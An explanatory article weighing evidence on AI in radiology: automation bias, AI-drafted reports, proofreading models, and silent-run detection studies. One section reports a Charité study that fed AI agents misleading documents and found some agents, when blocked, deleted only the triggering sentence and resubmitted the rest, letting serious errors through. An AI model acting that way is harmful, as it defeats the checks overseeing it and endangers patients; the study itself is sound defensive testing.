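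A department could also choose which radiologists see the output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a 2026 brain MRI study in which a language model helped the least experienced readers most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally. In that setting, switching the tool off for experts would reduce accuracy only slightly, but the less experienced readers who kept it would still need supervision.

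With deferral, the software handles the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to a human. In the invented screening programme, suppose the AI refers the 20% of unflagged mammograms with the lowest confidence scores, including four of the six cancers it missed. Radiologists who read only the flagged and referred mammograms would save about 52 hours per 10,000 women but wouldn't see the other two cancers. If the AI had given all six cancers high confidence scores, radiologists would save the same time but see none of the six. The value of deferral therefore depends on how often the software is wrong with high confidence, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

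Researchers can estimate these figures from stored scans and past readings, but the estimates assume that radiologists read referred cases exactly as they read ordinary ones. Radiologists may read referred cases more accurately, because a higher rate of cancer should make them search longer, or less accurately, because a higher share of the scans would be difficult. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies still evaluate algorithms separately from the radiologists who use them.

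### Reading before looking at the AI

A second look requires the most work from the radiologist, who has to complete an ordinary reading before the AI output appears. In the invented screening programme, reading 10,000 mammograms and examining the flags takes 71 hours in either order. If recording the first reading takes another five seconds per mammogram, the total rises to 85 hours, 22% more than without AI.

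The Milan experiment provides little evidence that this extra time protects radiologists from altered advice. They followed the advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first and abandoned a correct reading for it in 33.9% when it came second. The difference of four cases out of 180 could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a true reduction of about ten percentage points. The two rates also aren't fully comparable, because some radiologists who saw the advice first would have chosen the wrong category without it.

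This seems to conflict with *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experiment in which people answered first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer only 7% of the time. The results differ mostly because the 7% is a share of all answers, including those where the AI was right, while the Milan figure covers only cases with altered advice. Across all the cases in which the Milan radiologists decided first, they made 61 harmful changes in about 600 readings, or 10%. People in both experiments gave up correct answers they had already recorded.

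Delaying the AI's suggestions may also make them less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. In the Seoul study, though, three readers corrected a wrong diagnosis after the model suggested mucormycosis. RT Medical recommends recording a diagnosis first because confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The Seoul study can't test that advice because every reader started without AI help.

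Showing radiologists the AI output only after a first reading may protect their search for tumours better than it protects their final decision. The Milan radiologists were changing the grade of a mammogram, often on a fine distinction, and none of the reported results concern a tumour that the AI had left unmarked. Radiologists who have already searched the whole breast can't skip that search because the AI marked nothing, although they may still dismiss a faint finding after seeing its output. The ten Nottingham readers, who missed many unmarked cancers, could see the AI output while they read. Repeating their experiment with the output hidden at first would test whether this order protects the search, and whether radiologists who know that the AI output is coming still do the first reading carefully.

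Pesapane's team recommends that radiologists first read the images without AI and write down their findings, and that they be trained on the errors AI commonly makes. Even if the written record prevents no errors at the time, it shows how often each radiologist changes their mind after seeing the AI's findings and whether the change was right. It may also affect how jurors judge a missed cancer.

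## AI-drafted reports and software that checks them

Radiologists who record their own findings before seeing the AI output write the whole report themselves. Those who get an AI-drafted report start from its description of the scan, correct it and sign it. This could save time even if they search the image as carefully as before, because they dictate and type less. But they are also responsible for sentences they didn't write, so they have to check each one.

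### How a model writes a draft

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and produces text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Northwestern, a US health system with twelve hospitals, developed for its plain X-rays.

The model receives the new X-ray and one earlier X-ray of the same patient, side by side in a single picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The model's image encoder divides the picture into 4,096 small squares and converts them into numbers that represent their contents. Its text decoder takes those numbers and a short prompt containing the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier X-ray and the radiologist's name. The name presumably helps the model imitate that radiologist's usual wording.

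The decoder then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible continuation is, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The whole draft takes about three seconds.

The model learns these probabilities from past reports, which contain many sentences describing normal findings. "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) is therefore a likely sentence for almost any chest X-ray, even when the encoder has picked up little about that part of the image. The radiologist cannot tell from the wording how strongly the image supports it.

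### Checking sentences instead of marks

Huang and colleagues print a sample draft for a patient with an artificial knee. According to the draft, the implant is in the expected position, there is no fracture or dislocation, and a large piece of bone at the back of the joint was already there on the earlier X-ray. A radiologist can check the first claim by examining the implant, but checking the second means following the outline of every bone, and checking the third means opening the earlier X-ray and finding the same spot. A box around the piece of bone would have shown the radiologist where to look for that one finding, but they would still have had to check the rest of the report without such help.

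Omissions are harder to find because the report contains no sentence about them to check. If the draft had left out a small tumour at the edge of the image, it would have read just as smoothly. A radiologist who compared each sentence with the image would have found them all correct and signed an incomplete report.

To check a draft fully, a radiologist therefore still has to search the image as usual. Reading the draft first could bias that search in the same way as marks do.

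### Twenty chest CTs with simulated drafts

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that measured both speed and errors. One qualified radiologist and two residents each reported 20 chest CT scans, half from a draft and half from a standard template for a normal chest. The scans that came with drafts differed between readers.

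The investigators had GPT-4 insert the findings from the original reports into the normal template, so no AI looked at the scans. They then had it add one to three errors to half of the drafts, including invented and missing findings.

The median time from opening a case to signing the report fell 24%, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with an AI draft, though most of the reduction came from one reader.

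| | Median with template | Median with draft | Mean with template | Mean with draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 678 s | 356 s | 717 s | 398 s |
| Reader 2 | 354 s | 312 s | 361 s | 322 s |
| Reader 3 | 904 s | 879 s | 947 s | 1,015 s |

Reader 3's mean rose although the median fell slightly, so a few drafts must have cost this reader a lot of time.

An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports written from drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in the 29 written from the template (0.38 per report), a difference that could easily be chance. Reports that began from a faulty draft weren't significantly worse either, but there were only about 15 of them. The paper doesn't report how many planted errors remained in the signed reports, which would have been the most direct measure of how well the readers checked the drafts.

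The drafts were also easier to check than real ones might be. Half had no planted errors, and the screen highlighted every abnormal finding, true or false. The highlighting would have drawn attention to an invented nodule but not to one the draft had left out. All three readers found that working from drafts took less mental effort, which is a benefit only if they saved that effort on typing rather than checking. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that develops drafting software.

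### Drafts in routine use at Northwestern

Huang and colleagues tested their model on real patients between November 2023 and April 2024. The model's draft appeared as a template in the radiologists' usual reporting software. The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they started using the model. They matched the two sets for the proportion of chest X-rays and left out reports that trainees had helped write.

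The mean time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, a saving of 29.4 seconds or 15.5%. The margin of error is 21.5 seconds, so the true average saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the model showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals is unlikely to explain the result.

Huang and colleagues estimate a total saving of more than 63 hours, which works out to 19 seconds per X-ray. Their average saving of 29.4 seconds per X-ray would give 98 hours, which fits their other estimate, a drop from about 79 to 67 shifts. Either figure is modest for a single X-ray, but the savings add up because a department reads so many.

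For a typical chest X-ray, radiologists changed, added or deleted 31 words for every 100 in the draft. For other X-rays, the figure was 63. These counts include changes of style as well as corrections, so they don't measure how many of the drafts were wrong.

Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports, half from each period, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. This makes a large decline unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. For example, if 5% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, a simple comparison of 400 reports with 400 others would probably not detect a rise to 7%. The raters also agreed unanimously on accuracy for only 61% of the reports.

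The number of later corrections barely changed, from 16 before the model to 17 with it, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed. At the 3 to 5% error rate that Knowable Magazine gives for diagnostic imaging, each set would contain 360 to 600 errors.

The study was not randomised, so the drafts may not have caused the time saving. Radiologists could choose when to use the draft template and may have used it more often for straightforward X-rays. The control group doesn't rule this out. The two sets of reports also concerned different patients. Finally, the study covers only the first months of use, when radiologists may have checked an unfamiliar tool more carefully than they would a year later. Randomly assigning each X-ray to a draft or an ordinary template would remove the first two problems, but addressing the third would take a longer study.

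The timings also don't separate looking at the image from writing the report. A saving of 29 seconds out of 189 could come entirely from less time spent dictating, in which case the search may be as thorough as before, or it could come from a shorter search. An eye tracker or a record of how long each image stayed open before the first edit would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Alerts from the text of a draft

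The Northwestern team also used the drafts to look for emergencies. A second program searched each draft for a pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall and can make the lung collapse. It looked for cases that seemed serious and unexpected, and left out patients such as those who had just had chest surgery. The team tested the program in a silent run, using real patients' X-rays but hiding the alerts from the doctors.

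Over eleven weeks the program raised 78 alerts across 97,651 X-rays, about one a day. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of the 78 patients had a pneumothorax. In 33 cases, radiologists called the treating doctors about a pneumothorax that met the program's criteria. The program had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 72.7%.

The radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist working from such a draft would have to rely on a faint sign to overrule a plainly worded sentence. The drafts may have missed other cases, because the study counted only those a radiologist had reported.

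The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas the radiologists' calls came after 24.5 minutes. In one case, the first reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the patient went home from the emergency department before the hospital called them back six hours later. In another, the treating team learned of the pneumothorax 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level suddenly dropped. An alert could have helped both patients, but a silent run can't show whether busy doctors would have acted on it.

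### What regulators have allowed

Two US drafting products for chest X-rays have received a breakthrough device designation from the FDA, which speeds up the review of promising technology. The designation is not a clearance, so the companies can't yet sell the products for routine care. Cognita Chest X-Ray received the designation in March 2026, as Hall (2026) reported in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*. Aidoc (2026) announced a designation for First Read in June. First Read analyses chest X-rays broadly, but its designation covers only four life-threatening findings.

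Radiologists at a large practice run by Radiology Partners already use Cognita's uncleared models under a research protocol. Radiology Partners owns Cognita through its subsidiary Mosaic Clinical Technologies. According to Mosaic's November 2026 press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, the models had drafted nearly 8 million reports by 22 October and were producing more than 37,000 a day. Early that year, the engineering professor had told CNN that automatic reports were probably still far off, which was wrong for at least this practice. The release still describes the models as investigational and not for sale in the United States.

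Elsewhere, some products are already on the market. a2z Radiology AI, which employs four of the three-reader experiment's authors, announced in November 2026 that a2z-Drafter had been certified as a medical device in the European Union. The software checks CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis for 182 findings and produces a structured list, which a hospital's reporting system can turn into sentences. The company says the radiologist still reviews the complete scan. The product has no FDA clearance.

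South Korea has approved DeepNoid's M4CXR as a medical device, according to Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”*. M4CXR covers at least 41 findings on chest X-rays and writes a preliminary report in 2.3 seconds.

The FDA (2026) is still deciding how to assess this kind of software. In August it published a discussion paper that proposes testing generative AI somewhat as medical schools and hospitals test doctors, first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that scrutiny would rise with a device's clinical importance and autonomy. The discussion paper sets no requirements for now.

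### What the companies report

The largest figures for speed and accuracy come from Mosaic, which sells radiology technology. In March 2026 it reported an 18% gain in efficiency on chest X-rays, according to Hall. By November the gain was 31% for X-rays and 27% for CT, Mosaic Clinical Technologies says. These figures compare radiologists who had read at least 50 drafts with their own earlier performance. The release mentions no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the Northwestern study that the drafts caused the whole improvement.

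To measure accuracy, the company ran its models on 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already reported without AI. Expert panels then reviewed a sample of the cases in which the model, the radiologist or both had reported a finding. The panels did not know which had reported it. The models found additional confirmed cases of all 50 conditions, about 40% more on average and 73% more for fractures on head CT.

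This measure counts what the model adds but not what it misses. Suppose radiologists found 100 fractures, and the model found 73 others but only 60 of the original 100. The additional detection would still be 73%, and a radiologist who relied on the draft could miss 40 fractures that they would otherwise have reported.

The panels also rated whole reports. On chest X-rays, 91.2% of the drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. On X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of the drafts and 6.5% of the original reports had a clinically significant error.

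If these figures hold up, the drafts are on average better than the reports radiologists wrote alone. But patients' care depends on the report the radiologist signs after editing the draft. That report could be better than either, if the radiologist corrects the draft's errors and keeps its additional findings, or worse, if the radiologist replaces correct statements with wrong ones. The release describes early results from clinical use as encouraging but gives no error rate for signed reports.

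Better drafts also make errors rarer, and people miss a larger share of rare targets. At Mosaic's rate, about nine in 100 chest X-ray drafts will have an error. If the radiologist checking them corrects 70% of those, two or three faulty reports remain. Suppose the software improves until only three drafts in 100 have an error, and the radiologist, who now seldom finds anything to correct, catches half of them. One or two faulty reports then remain, fewer than before even though the radiologist catches a smaller share of the errors.

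Mosaic says it watches for over-reliance by monitoring how often radiologists keep or change the AI's findings and how long they take to sign the report. But radiologists should change fewer findings as the drafts improve, so a falling correction rate is not by itself a sign of carelessness.

### Software that proofreads reports

Hospitals can also use a language model to proofread reports, whether a person or an AI wrote them. The model flags likely mistakes, such as "left" in the findings but "right" in the conclusion, or a size in centimetres that should be in millimetres.

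Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, China. It flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists confirmed an error in 117 of those (56.5%). The most common errors were omissions (56), and only 6 concerned the wrong side of the body. Of the 90 false alerts, 17 contained suggestions that would still have improved the report. The test used stored reports, so no radiologist had to deal with the alerts during a shift.

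The number of errors it missed in those 800 reports is unclear. In a separate test with 64 planted errors, it found 84% after the investigators showed it six example reports. Two senior radiologists found 84% and 94% of the same errors, and two residents found about half.

A larger study had far fewer false alerts. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3 on 95,582 non-emergency reports from a hospital in Kunming. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of the reports. The software caught 99% of these, and 90% of its alerts were correct.

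GPT-4, an older model, did much worse. In *GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool for Head CT Reports*, it raised false alerts on only 1.79% of a set of supposedly error-free reports, but just 5% of its alerts were correct. The next table converts the three results into alerts per 1,000 reports, with the first and last rows calculated from the published percentages.

| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that were right |
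|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head CT reports | 1 | 18 | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, emergency reports | 146 | 113 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3, Kunming reports | 46 | 5 | 90% |

GPT-4 gave fewer false alerts than DeepSeek-R1, but its reports contained hardly any errors. When errors are rare, most alerts are false, as in cancer screening, so a hospital needs to know how often its own reports contain errors to predict how a checker will perform.

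The figures also depend on what counts as an error. HealthDay's *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models Enhance Error ID in Radiology Reports* describes a test in which two radiologists reviewed 200 reports from a specially trained checker. Both confirmed an error in 99 of the reports, and at least one did in 163. The checker was right about half the time if both radiologists must agree, and about four-fifths of the time if one is enough. Northwestern's sample knee draft shows how such disagreements arise. Its findings mention the large piece of bone, but its conclusion covers only the implant. A proofreading program could reasonably flag this as an omission, while a radiologist might have left the bone out because it was old and unimportant.

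### Whether a proofreader removes work

A proofreading program saves time only if it replaces work that people now do. In the Kunming hospital, senior radiologists review every report that junior colleagues draft. Wang and colleagues timed three radiologists proofreading text without images. The radiologists took between 56 and 68 seconds per report, while Qwen3 took 6 seconds. If the software took over the proofreading and the senior radiologist looked only at the images and the alerts, the review could become shorter.

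Unless someone gives up a task, every alert adds work, though perhaps not much. If a radiologist needs 30 seconds to deal with each alert, the Qwen3 alerts would take about 26 minutes per 1,000 reports, or 33 seconds for each error found. The DeepSeek-R1 alerts would take a little over two hours, or 53 seconds per error. The GPT-4 alerts would take less than ten minutes but would identify only one error.

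Even the two hours come to less than 8 seconds per report, compared with the 29 seconds per report that drafts saved at Northwestern. A hospital could therefore use both tools and still save time. The greater danger may be that radiologists who see too many false alerts start to ignore them, as *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* warns, and so leave real errors uncorrected even when the software finds them.

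Proofreading may also be less useful for AI drafts than for the human reports in these studies. People mix up sides, mistype words and forget to repeat a finding in the conclusion. A language model may make fewer such slips. If it overlooks a lung nodule, it will probably leave the nodule out of both the findings and the conclusion, so the text will be consistent. Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader can recognise from the text alone, so their 99% sensitivity doesn't apply to a finding missing from the whole report.

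### Blocking an error before it enters the record

Software can also check an AI's work when the AI tries to save it. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Charité hospital in Berlin with AI agents, language models that can search records and write in them. The agents recorded whether someone had told the treating doctor about a finding, prepared radiology summaries for cancer meetings, and updated the status of follow-up scans, but they didn't interpret images.

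The investigators wrote 48 cases about invented patients. For 43 of them, they made a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that placed a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 attempts.

At the first level, the system enforced only basic checks, such as whether the agent had permission to write in a record. The second level added 11 fixed rules, such as requiring that a cited report exist and be current. At the third level, another language model compared each proposed entry with the patient's documents. If a check failed, the system blocked the entry and told the agent why. The agent could then revise the entry up to two times.

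| | Attempts with a serious error | Blocked actions | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | – | – |
| With rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| With rules and a model as checker | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

A serious error was one that could immediately affect a patient's care, such as the wrong side of the body for a treatment. Adding the rules and the checker to the permissions cut these errors by about a third. The improvement from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the further improvement from the checker probably isn't. The choice of agent mattered more than either addition. With permissions only, the best agent made serious errors in 7.3% of attempts and the worst in 27.1%.

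In one case, a CT scan had unexpectedly shown a clot in the lung arteries, and nobody had told the treating doctors. The agent recorded this correctly but added that someone had communicated a different finding, from the previous day's X-ray. A doctor who read the entry might have assumed that the patient's team already knew the CT results. A rule blocked the entry because it cited a report from another examination. The agent then removed the sentence about the X-ray and requested a call about the clot.

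About two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct entry. With both layers in place, there were 404 unnecessary blocks, and about 34 fewer attempts ended in a serious error than with permissions only. That is roughly twelve unnecessary blocks for each serious error avoided, although the justified blocks also stopped some less serious errors. The unnecessary blocks caused little disruption in the simulation, since the agents revised their own entries and completed about as many tasks as before. If a radiologist had to spend a minute resolving each unnecessary block, avoiding one serious error would take about 12 minutes of their time.

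In 24% of the attempts in which at least one wrong entry was justifiably blocked, a serious error still got through, sometimes because the agent deleted only the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest. The error rates may not apply to hospitals, since the cases were invented and the investigators designed many of them to mislead. Eminovic and colleagues point out that real entries of this kind look complete, so nobody may check them again.

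### When the checker makes the same mistake

Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the attempts with a misleading document ended in a serious error. When the agents made a serious error, they had usually read the document but failed to recognise that it was wrong. They opened it in 83% of the attempts, equally often with or without a serious error, and 58% of their seriously wrong written statements cited it as the source.

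The checking model could read the same documents as the agents, so it could make the same misjudgement. For two of the agents, the investigators tried replacing it with a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. One of these agents used the same model as the original checker, which might have made the checker too likely to approve that agent's work. The replacement blocked about half as many actions as the original but didn't reduce serious errors. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that a more capable checker helps little if it has the same misleading evidence.

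A checker that makes the same mistakes as the drafting AI can be much less useful than its test results suggest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and the checker caught 80% of planted errors in a test. If it does equally well on real drafts, it misses 10 errors. But if 25 of the 50 errors come from faint findings or misleading letters that the checker also misjudges, it catches none of those and 80% of the other 25, so it misses 30. Ignoring false alerts, the chance that a draft without an alert contains a serious error rises from 1 in 96 to 1 in 33.

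Using a different model for the check would not necessarily solve this. Proofreading software that checks only the text cannot detect findings that the drafting model missed in the image. A second model that reads the image can detect them, but it may have learned from similar reports and miss similar findings. A hospital can measure this overlap by running both models on the same past scans and counting the errors they share. The radiologist adds independent evidence by searching the image, but not by rereading a draft that the software has already passed.

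## Hospital deployments: catching missed findings and learning from disagreements

A hospital can get that independent evidence by hiding the AI output until the radiologist has finished the report, then comparing the two readings. Where they differ, at least one is wrong, and someone can find out which.

### Two ways to keep the first reading independent

In a silent run, such as the Northwestern team's test of its pneumothorax alerts, investigators compare AI output hidden from radiologists with the finished reports. The hospital learns how the software performs on its own patients before any errors can mislead anyone. The patients benefit only if someone acts on the results. If reviewers find a tumour missing from a report, someone has to tell the patient, so the hospital needs to decide before the run begins who will do that.

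When the software is used for a second look after reporting, it compares its output with the finished report and raises an alert if they differ. A radiologist then reopens the scan and decides whether to amend the report, so the patient can benefit straight away.

With either method, the radiologist can't copy a mark or be reassured by an unmarked scan during the first reading. But with a second look, the radiologist knows that software will check the report, so they may search less carefully. Counting the findings that the software catches won't reveal this, because a careless first reading leaves more for the software to find and so raises the count.

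### The Northwell aneurysm study

Northwell Health, a large US hospital network, ran Aidoc's aneurysm software on 3,856 CT angiograms, which are CT scans taken after an injection that makes the blood vessels stand out. Radiologists read all of the scans in routine practice without access to the AI results, according to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026). Where the radiologist and the software disagreed, independent neuroradiologists decided which was right, according to Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans*.

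The AI found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%. The radiologists' positive calls were more often correct, with a positive predictive value of 92.7% compared with 78.2% for the AI. The AI produced 101 findings that were missing from the reports. The experts confirmed 55 of these findings and rejected 46. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI missed.

The remaining numbers follow from these, if each scan counts as one finding.

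| | Radiologist reported an aneurysm | Radiologist reported none |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged an aneurysm | 110, counted as real | 101, of which 55 were real |
| AI flagged nothing | 41, of which 30 were real | About 3,600, counted as normal |

The radiologists therefore found 140 real aneurysms, and the AI's 55 would have raised that by 39%.

Radiologists and AI agreed on more than 96% of the scans, but software that never flagged anything would also have agreed with the radiologists 96% of the time, because they reported an aneurysm on only about 151 scans. Sutter Health's *AI Support at Scale Sets One Health System Apart* describes Aidoc-supported results as closely aligned with radiologists' readings in more than 10,000 cases compared before the tools went live. When most scans are normal, a hospital learns far more from having experts settle the disagreements than from the rate of agreement.

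The 39% gain also assumes that radiologists would accept every correct alert, so the AI may add less in use. If they had accepted every alert, they would have found all 195 known aneurysms, but 57 of their 252 positive reports would have been wrong. If they had instead accepted 80% of the correct alerts and 10% of the false ones, they would have found 44 additional aneurysms, a gain of 31%, and about 92% of their positive reports would have been right. A silent run can't show which of these is closer to what radiologists would do, because nobody had to respond to an alert.

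It also doesn't show that the extra findings help patients. Lead author Shlomit Stein told Medical News Today that the AI mostly found small aneurysms, which can still matter because the risk also depends on shape and location (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection*). But unruptured aneurysms are fairly common, and many never cause symptoms. Some of the 55 patients might have avoided a bleed in the brain, while others would have had years of follow-up scans and worry over an aneurysm that was never going to burst.

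### How many reviews each aneurysm costs

The experts reviewed 101 AI-only findings to confirm 55 aneurysms, an average of 1.8 reviews per aneurysm. Among hospital inpatients, the AI found 18 additional aneurysms and raised 7 false alarms, or 1.4 reviews per aneurysm. Among outpatients, it found only four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms, so the average was more than two reviews per aneurysm.

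Other studies show how much the work of checking false alarms can vary. In a test reported in AuntMinnie's *AI software flags missed intracranial aneurysms on CTA*, a commercial system flagged 34 suspected missed aneurysms among 2,617 stored CT angiograms, and at least two of three neuroradiologists agreed with 23 of them. *Worthwhile or Not?* reports a much less favourable result on routine brain MRI, where reviewers dismissed 248 of the AI's 314 marks as irrelevant, including 111 that were unrelated to any artery.

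| | AI findings missing from the reports | Judged real | Reviews per real finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell, all patients | 101 | 55 | 1.8 |
| Northwell, inpatients | 25 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Stored CT angiograms | 34 | 23 | 1.5 |
| Routine brain MRI, clearest findings only | 311 | 14 | 22 |
| Routine brain MRI, including doubtful findings | 311 | 63 | 5 |

A related MRI study, *Evaluation of AI-Powered Routine Screening of Clinically Acquired cMRIs*, found much the same problem, with 123 of 182 AI findings judged irrelevant. Part of the contrast may come from the scans, since doctors usually request an angiogram to see the blood vessels but request a routine brain MRI for many reasons.

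At Northwell's rate, the reviews take little time. If each takes five minutes, all 101 take about eight and a half hours, or nine minutes per additional aneurysm found. Having a second radiologist read all 3,856 scans at ten minutes each would take more than 640 hours.

Deciding who should review the alerts is harder. Northwell used specialist neuroradiologists who hadn't written the original reports. In routine use, an alert would probably go to the radiologist who had just reported the scan, who knows the case but may be inclined to defend the first answer. A neuroradiologist would be a better judge, but many hospitals don't have one on duty at night, and the AI performed well in the emergency department, where alerts arrive at all hours. A sensible compromise might be for the first radiologist to review every alert and send a neuroradiologist only those they reject or can't decide on.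 This would guard against hasty dismissals, but nobody would check the alerts the first radiologist accepted too quickly.

### The LiON liver study

The Liver Diagnosis Network (LiON) is an AI system for detecting liver lesions on contrast-enhanced CT scans. *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, that used LiON as an additional reader for 10,333 patients in routine care. The system helped find 51 lesions that radiologists had overlooked, 15 of which were confirmed as malignant. Radiologists amended 37 reports, and 22 cases went to a meeting of specialists or led to a change in treatment.

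Unlike in Northwell's silent run, doctors in this trial acted on the results. The trial found one overlooked lesion for every 203 patients and one overlooked cancer for every 689.

The software's overall accuracy in the trial was 0.952 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier, which measures the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Its accuracy had been 0.975 on stored scans from 22,251 patients, and 0.924 in those with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that makes tumours harder to recognise. A department with many cirrhosis patients can expect accuracy closer to 0.924.

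The number of reviews each lesion took depends on where the hospital sets the alarm threshold, so these accuracy figures don't determine it. If LiON raised a false alarm in 1% of the patients, radiologists would have reviewed about 100 normal scans to find the 51 lesions. At 5%, they would have reviewed about 500, or ten for each lesion. Yesil doesn't report how many false alarms there were and notes that the trial couldn't measure how much strain they would cause over time.

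### What a trial without a control group leaves open

The LiON trial was a single-arm trial in which AI was used for every patient. This design works for counting overlooked lesions, since each patient's own report serves as the comparison, but it can't show what would have happened later without AI. A surgeon preparing for an operation might have noticed some of the lesions, or a follow-up scan a few months later might have revealed them in time. The trial also measured diagnosis rather than survival, so it doesn't show whether finding 15 cancers earlier helped those patients live longer.

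The LiON results also don't rule out that radiologists read less carefully at first because they knew the software would check. Suppose they would overlook 40 lesions in 10,333 patients when working unaided, but 55 when they know LiON will check. If LiON then caught 51 of those 55, it would appear to have prevented 51 misses, but the number of missed lesions would have fallen by only 36, from 40 to 4.

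A trial with a control group could measure that difference. The protocol *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection* describes a blinded trial in several hospitals with an unusual control group. Some radiologists get a working aneurysm detector, and the others get a sham AI that looks the same but hardly ever finds an aneurysm. In a validation set of 1,810 cases, the real model identified 93% of the patients with an aneurysm and the sham identified 2%. Their specificity was almost identical, at 79% and 80%, so both groups should see similar rates of false alarms.

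If patients do better with the real AI than with the sham, the cause can't be that radiologists paid more attention because they were using AI. But a sham that fails to flag nearly every aneurysm could make radiologists less suspicious. If they see its output while they are still reading, they might do worse than they would without AI, and the comparison would exaggerate the benefit of the real model. A third group without AI would show whether this happened, although its radiologists would know which group they were in.

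### What belongs in a log of disagreements

A department can keep learning from disagreements after a research study ends if it records them. A useful entry contains the radiologist's first reading, the AI output, the signed report and the patient's eventual diagnosis. The diagnosis may take months to confirm through a biopsy, an operation or a later scan. Without it, the log shows whether the radiologist accepted the AI's finding, but not which of them was correct. The entry should also name the scanner and the software version, since either may explain a cluster of errors.

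Even a small log can help identify where radiologists and AI disagree. In *Rogue AI*, four radiologists compared their readings of 140 CT angiograms of the head with AI results over three months. They disagreed with the AI on 39 scans (28%), some of which involved more than one problem. There were 18 disagreements about blood vessel density, 14 about a blocked large artery, 12 about bleeding and 4 about blood flow.

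The paper describes the conditions that caused trouble. For instance, after the brain has been deprived of oxygen, the spaces at its base can look bright on CT, as can fresh blood. Other cases involved a colloid cyst (a benign growth) and a surgical bypass that had rerouted an artery. A radiologist who knows these patterns can check for them in seconds when the AI reports a bleed or a blockage. The overall rate of 28% is less useful because the radiologists' impressions served as the standard, and nobody independently checked the 101 scans on which they agreed with the AI.

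Some log entries can't be closed quickly, even after an expert review. A study covered by Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) looked at women with interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed between a normal mammogram and the next one due. The software had given its highest risk scores to 23.1% of these women three screening rounds before the cancer, and to 39.4% on the last mammogram before diagnosis. Most reviewers would have recorded the early scores as false alarms, because there was nothing to see. Some may have been lucky guesses, but staff can't find out if they close the entry on the day of the scan.

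### Errors that both readers made

Logging only the cases in which the radiologist overruled the AI would be easiest for many departments, but it misses the errors that matter most for automation bias. In the invented screening programme used earlier, the biased reader misses 6.3 of the 60 cancers with AI switched on. The AI flagged 2.7 of these and the reader dismissed the flag, so the log includes them. The other 3.6 go unrecorded because the AI left them unmarked and the reader also judged the mammograms normal.

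Half of those 3.6 are cancers that the same reader would have found without AI. The log would show the reader changing a suspicious grade to normal after the AI marked nothing, but only if the reader had recorded a first reading.

An independent first reading can't reveal a cancer that both the reader and the AI miss. At Northwell, experts reviewed only the scans on which the radiologist and the AI disagreed, so a scan was counted as normal if both missed an aneurysm on it. A method from wildlife surveys gives a rough estimate of how many aneurysms both missed. Of the 140 aneurysms that the radiologists found, the AI also found 110, or 79%. If the AI found the same share of the aneurysms that the radiologists missed, then the radiologists missed 70, of which the AI found 55 and missed 15.

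That would lower the radiologists' sensitivity from 71.8% to about 67% and the AI's from 84.6% to 79%. The true figures are probably lower still, because tiny aneurysms are hard for both to see and both are likely to miss some of the same ones. The Mosaic Clinical Technologies evaluation of drafted reports also leaves out findings that both the radiologists and the AI missed.

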